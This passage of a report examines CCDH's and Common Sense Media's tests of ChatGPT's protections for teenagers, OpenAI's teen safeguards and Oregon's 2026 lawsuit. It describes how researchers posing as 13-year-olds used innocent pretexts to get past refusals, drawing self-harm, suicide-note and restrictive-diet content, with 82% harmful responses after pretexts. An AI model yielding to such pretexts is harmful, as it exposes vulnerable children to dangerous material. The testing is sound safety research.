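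Mistakes in the other direction are harder to correct. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a teenager has turned 18, the protections end and so does any link to a parent. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the teenager and any linked parent receive a warning about a week beforehand. Only the teenager can then verify their age. A 15-year-old who wants fewer restrictions has no obvious reason to correct the mistake, unlike an adult wrongly treated as a teenager. OpenAI gave no error rates in either announcement.

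Age prediction would also have made little difference to CCDH's test, because the researchers gave their age as 13 and OpenAI already had the information it needed to protect them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI combined most of these measures in a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, announced on 18 August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users are placed in this version automatically if they state an age from 13 to 17 or the system judges them to be under 18. It covers free and paid personal accounts. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes the version as "the same capable ChatGPT" with additional tools and protections.

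Much of the launch was about schoolwork. ChatGPT can suggest study mode when a teenager seems to want a finished assignment, and teenagers or parents can also schedule the mode for certain hours. The safety changes included the new alerts about disordered eating and reminders before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. OpenAI also began to publish test results for under-18 protections in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. These tests are broader than the October figures, covering eating disorders and age-restricted goods as well as self-harm, violence and sexual content.

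The new rules on emotional language come closest to addressing CCDH's argument about human-like design. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed the follow-up offers that CCDH had criticised.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*). This was a change from September 2025, when OpenAI called parental controls the most effective way to get a teenager into the age-appropriate version. Ortutay noted that OpenAI still did not verify users' ages. Later tests examined whether the protections worked.

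### Did the report cause the changes?

OpenAI launched parental controls less than eight weeks after CCDH reported that it had found none that worked. The timing suggests a possible link, but OpenAI did not mention CCDH in any of the announcements described here. It said that Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had informed the parental controls, and that the American Psychological Association had reviewed a draft of the under-18 principles. When ChatGPT for Teens appeared, Ortutay reminded readers of CCDH's research.

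The evidence that the Raine case influenced OpenAI is stronger. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to wait until after its next major update to say more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to speak sooner. In the same post, it promised to introduce parental controls "soon". So cases of actual harm affected at least the timing of the announcement. They may not have prompted the controls themselves, because OpenAI said a week later that it had begun building family features "earlier this year", which could mean any month from January to August.

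The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry within weeks of CCDH's report. SQ Magazine linked OpenAI's September measures to the wrongful-death lawsuit and growing scrutiny from lawmakers, and eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* gave similar reasons for the December principles. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three posts from OpenAI on teenagers' safety in two weeks of September, a pace that suggests pressure from several directions.

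CCDH could have been part of that pressure without being credited. For example, an official who had read the Associated Press story might have raised it with OpenAI. The clinical specialties in OpenAI's 2 September recruitment announcement also closely resemble CCDH's themes, although anybody listing the main risks to teenagers' health would probably choose the same ones.

The case that the report influenced OpenAI is stronger for some changes than for others. OpenAI had announced the break reminders and the work on detecting distress before the report came out, and it must have been preparing GPT-5 for months. For parental controls and age prediction, the report was at most one pressure among several, and the lawsuit was probably a greater one. The alerts about disordered eating most closely match CCDH's worst result, but they came a year later, and OpenAI did not connect them to the report.

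## Repeat tests and lawsuits, September 2025 to December 2026

CCDH published a follow-up, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, on 14 October 2025. It compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model GPT-5 had replaced, and GPT-5 did worse by CCDH's count.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o with 120 prompts each about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). In one example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note and GPT-5 wrote it. In another, GPT-4o told a user who asked about self-harm to get help, while GPT-5 supplied the information.

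GPT-5's 53% matches the headline figure in *Fake Friend* only by coincidence. Comparing GPT-4o's two results, 53% in July and 43% in October, is more useful. But CCDH used 120 prompts in October instead of 60, and OpenAI offered more than one version of GPT-4o. Either could explain the ten-point drop without the model having become any safer.

The gap between the two models could also be partly chance. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, the difference would be 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±13. If both models received the same prompts, it is better to compare only the prompts on which they differed. Among those, the prompts on which GPT-5 did worse must outnumber the prompts on which it did better by 11. The totals are consistent with a split of 11 to 0, which would be strong evidence that GPT-5 was less safe, but also with a split of 30 to 19, which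 could well be chance.

CCDH's slides from May 2026, hosted on the European Union's Better Internet for Kids (2026) site, give follow-up offer rates of 99% for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o, a difference that chance cannot explain. In July, however, CCDH had found follow-up offers in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful responses. This suggests that CCDH used a different version of GPT-4o in October or counted the offers differently, so the jump from 9% to 99% may exaggerate what changed for ordinary users.

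CCDH blamed safe completions, the training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. It argued that this method prevented unsafe answers less effectively than the older approach of refusing, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). It also urged European regulators to intervene. CCDH's explanation is plausible, because its yes-or-no label has no category for the partial answers that safe completions encourage. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safe completions.

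OpenAI objected that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the update in question, released on 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had worked on the update, and OpenAI said it reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. CCDH's result is therefore limited evidence about ChatGPT after that date, but people had been using the earlier GPT-5 since August. The update was aimed at emotional distress, which is only part of what CCDH tested.

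### Twenty reports to OpenAI

CCDH had also tested what happened when a teenager complained. On 16 September 2025, its researchers used a VPN to create an Irish account for "Mimi", a 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders, sometimes using a pretext. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses, one at a time, through the web form OpenAI offers under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

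OpenAI replied once in the following two weeks, on 24 September, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply didn't identify which report it was about, address the harmful content or explain what Mimi could do next. OpenAI may have grouped the 20 reports from the same account and answered them together, but a 13-year-old would have had no way of knowing that. The test measured only whether OpenAI replied, so staff may have read the reports and acted on them.

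In the example conversations CCDH published from the app, GPT-5 typically responded to a pretext by calling the topic sensitive, promising to keep the answer safe or educational, and then producing material that CCDH considered harmful enough to redact. Because of the redactions, readers can't judge how dangerous the answers were. Not every follow-up offer encouraged harm. After one restrictive diet plan, GPT-5 offered to write a nutritious and safe one instead.

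### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

In November, Common Sense Media (2025), working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions common among young people.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the Institute confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and sent the same prompts again. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in total before and after the launch. This design is better suited to measuring change than any of CCDH's, because the questions and the types of account stayed the same. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rated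 the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it until it was safe.

Some protections worked. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions that would aid suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. *Fake Friend* was alarming because ChatGPT had given these kinds of answers, so this is the best evidence from outside OpenAI that ChatGPT had improved.

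ChatGPT was worse at directing teenagers to help. The Institute judged that 201 of the prompts sent after the launch called for a crisis or medical resource, and ChatGPT gave one in 74% of cases. It named a crisis hotline in 23%, according to Megaw (2026), *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work*. It encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases, but the Institute did not count this as a resource. So 26% of answers counted as failures, but most of these, at least 20% of all answers, must have recommended talking to an adult. That is less serious than ignoring a crisis, although it doesn't help a teenager who has no adult to trust.

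OpenAI responded that, in its own larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed hotlines to users under 18 more often over the period. This doesn't answer the criticism, because ChatGPT can display more hotlines and still miss a quarter of the cases that call for one.

The Institute and OpenAI also disagreed about three other features:

| Feature | What the testers found | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | None on more than a dozen new linked accounts, after up to an hour of talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Testers often began before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
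| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13 | The system needs several signals and up to two weeks, and applies weaker protections in the meantime |
| Study mode at set hours | Teenagers could leave the mode easily | It designed the feature to be flexible |

The Institute did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the seriousness of a teenager's messages. OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with this result, because older accounts would have had time to finish linking. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day and then sending an explicit message. If OpenAI is right, its system is better than the test suggests, but parents who link an account during a crisis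 may have no alerts for the first few hours.

The Institute tested age prediction "over many days", which may have been less than the two weeks OpenAI says it needs. OpenAI has reason not to rely on a single message, since an adult may be joking or asking on behalf of a child. But two weeks is a long time to leave a 13-year-old without the full protections after she has given her age.

The Institute said ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person, despite OpenAI's new rules against this. CCDH had made the same complaint about human-like design. The Institute takes money from philanthropy and technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full control over its findings.

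### *Safety Not Found*

CCDH published its own test of the new protections in November 2026. For *Safety Not Found*, it set up one account each in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada, all with birth dates that made the users 13. OpenAI's rules should have placed all four in ChatGPT for Teens. The researchers linked each to an adult's account in the same country.

Of 120 initial prompts on CCDH's three usual themes, 41% produced harmful responses, according to Tech Times UK (2026). The researchers then tried pretexts on the prompts that had drawn safe answers, which raised the share to 82%. Pretexts therefore worked on about 49 of the 71 prompts that ChatGPT had initially handled safely, or roughly seven in ten.

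This fills a gap in *Fake Friend*, which did not separate harmful answers given after a pretext from those given without one. It also shows that OpenAI's new principles for teenagers had not solved the problem. In one case, after the researcher claimed an innocent purpose, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye note to parents within a minute. In another, it said it could not produce extremely restrictive meal plans, then gave hypothetical examples. The rate for eating disorders was 50%, and it had also been above average in 2025.

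CCDH's 41% seems to conflict with Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally withheld dangerous instructions, but the two groups may have counted different things. CCDH labelled a response harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable harmful behaviour, or if it presented such behaviour as positive or normal. Many responses with warnings or crisis resources still met that definition. CCDH could therefore count a general description of a dangerous practice as harmful even if Common Sense Media would not consider it an instruction. *Safety Not Found* gives examples of ChatGPT going well beyond general description, but they don't show how often this happened.

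The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. One account per country is too few to show much about differences between countries. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not list drugs as a reason for an alert, so no alerts about them were expected. But in August it had promised alerts about disordered eating, and none came.

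Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports CCDH as saying that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". Whether that is accurate depends on whether a case means a harmful answer or a family. A parent needs only one alert about a child in danger, and two of the four parents received one. OpenAI's point about the time it takes to link accounts could also apply here, depending on how long the researchers waited before starting.

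### Did ChatGPT improve between 2025 and 2026?

It is tempting to set the 41% against the 53% from *Fake Friend* and conclude that ChatGPT had become safer. But the 41% comes from teenage accounts and the 53% from the API, so the two figures measure different things:

| Test | Registered age | Pretexts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, July 2025 | None | Almost none | 53% of 1,200 responses |
| Chats, July 2025 | 13 | Yes | 75% of 60 prompts |
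| First attempts, 2026 | 13 | No | 41% of 120 prompts |
| After pretexts, 2026 | 13 | Yes | 82% of 120 prompts |

The 75% and 82% figures are the most comparable, since both come from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and include answers given after a pretext. On their own, they would suggest that ChatGPT had become slightly worse.

They don't support that conclusion either. Even if CCDH had drawn both sets of prompts at random from the same pool, the 7-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. The true margin could be wider if CCDH sent the same questions from all four accounts in 2026, because it would then have tested far fewer than 120 separate questions.

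The procedures also differed. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) held one long conversation for each persona and accepted some of ChatGPT's offers along the way. In 2026, they retried the prompts that had drawn safe answers. A more persistent researcher will get more harmful answers from the same chatbot. CCDH also changed its definition of harm from an answer that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour to one that enables or normalises it. The new wording closely follows the definition it used in its test of the European complaint form. The old and new definitions overlap heavily, but nobody has applied both to the same responses.

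CCDH's results therefore can't show whether ChatGPT became safer or more dangerous for teenagers, but they do show that a simple pretext still worked most of the time, more than a year after *Fake Friend* described the problem. To measure a trend, CCDH would need to send its original 60 prompts from similar accounts, limit retries, and have the same people label the old and new answers without knowing which were which.

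### Oregon's lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI in Multnomah County Circuit Court. The state accuses the company of breaking Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law, by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate safeguards. It seeks at least $2.035 billion in damages, plus civil penalties for each wilful violation. It also wants a court order requiring stronger age checks, clearer information about risks, and parental controls and alerts that work as OpenAI promised.

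In its 53-page complaint, Oregon alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a child using ChatGPT, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). CCDH found the same weakness when it registered its accounts in July 2025. The state also alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and that it did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

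Megaw reports that the state's complaint cites Common Sense Media's finding that accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to teenage protections, even when testers said they were 13. OpenAI's objections to that testing are therefore likely to matter in court. The allegation about alerts is too broad if it means parents never receive them, since both Common Sense Media and CCDH received some. The narrower claim that parents can't rely on alerts fits the evidence much better.

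Rayfield told OPB that the lawsuit arose from incidents across the country and concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection, not from a specific incident in Oregon. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company would keep working with experts and adding safeguards, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. He also said OpenAI wanted industry-wide rules. The statement did not address Oregon's specific allegations and was nearly identical to one OpenAI had issued after other states sued it in October.

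CCDH said that its *Fake Friend* research was helping Oregon's case, but the state's public statements support this only indirectly. In *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice wrote that "multiple studies" had shown ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, and writing suicide notes. The department did not name the studies in that passage, but CCDH had reported all of these behaviors in *Fake Friend*.

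*Fake Friend* would support some of Oregon's claims better than others. CCDH tested ChatGPT a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so the report can't show that OpenAI's launch promises were false. It could help show what OpenAI knew, because the company saw the findings in August 2025 and commented on them to the Associated Press. For that purpose, the recorded conversations with 13-year-old personas matter more than the 53% figure, because they gave OpenAI specific examples of its product failing children, whatever the overall rate was.
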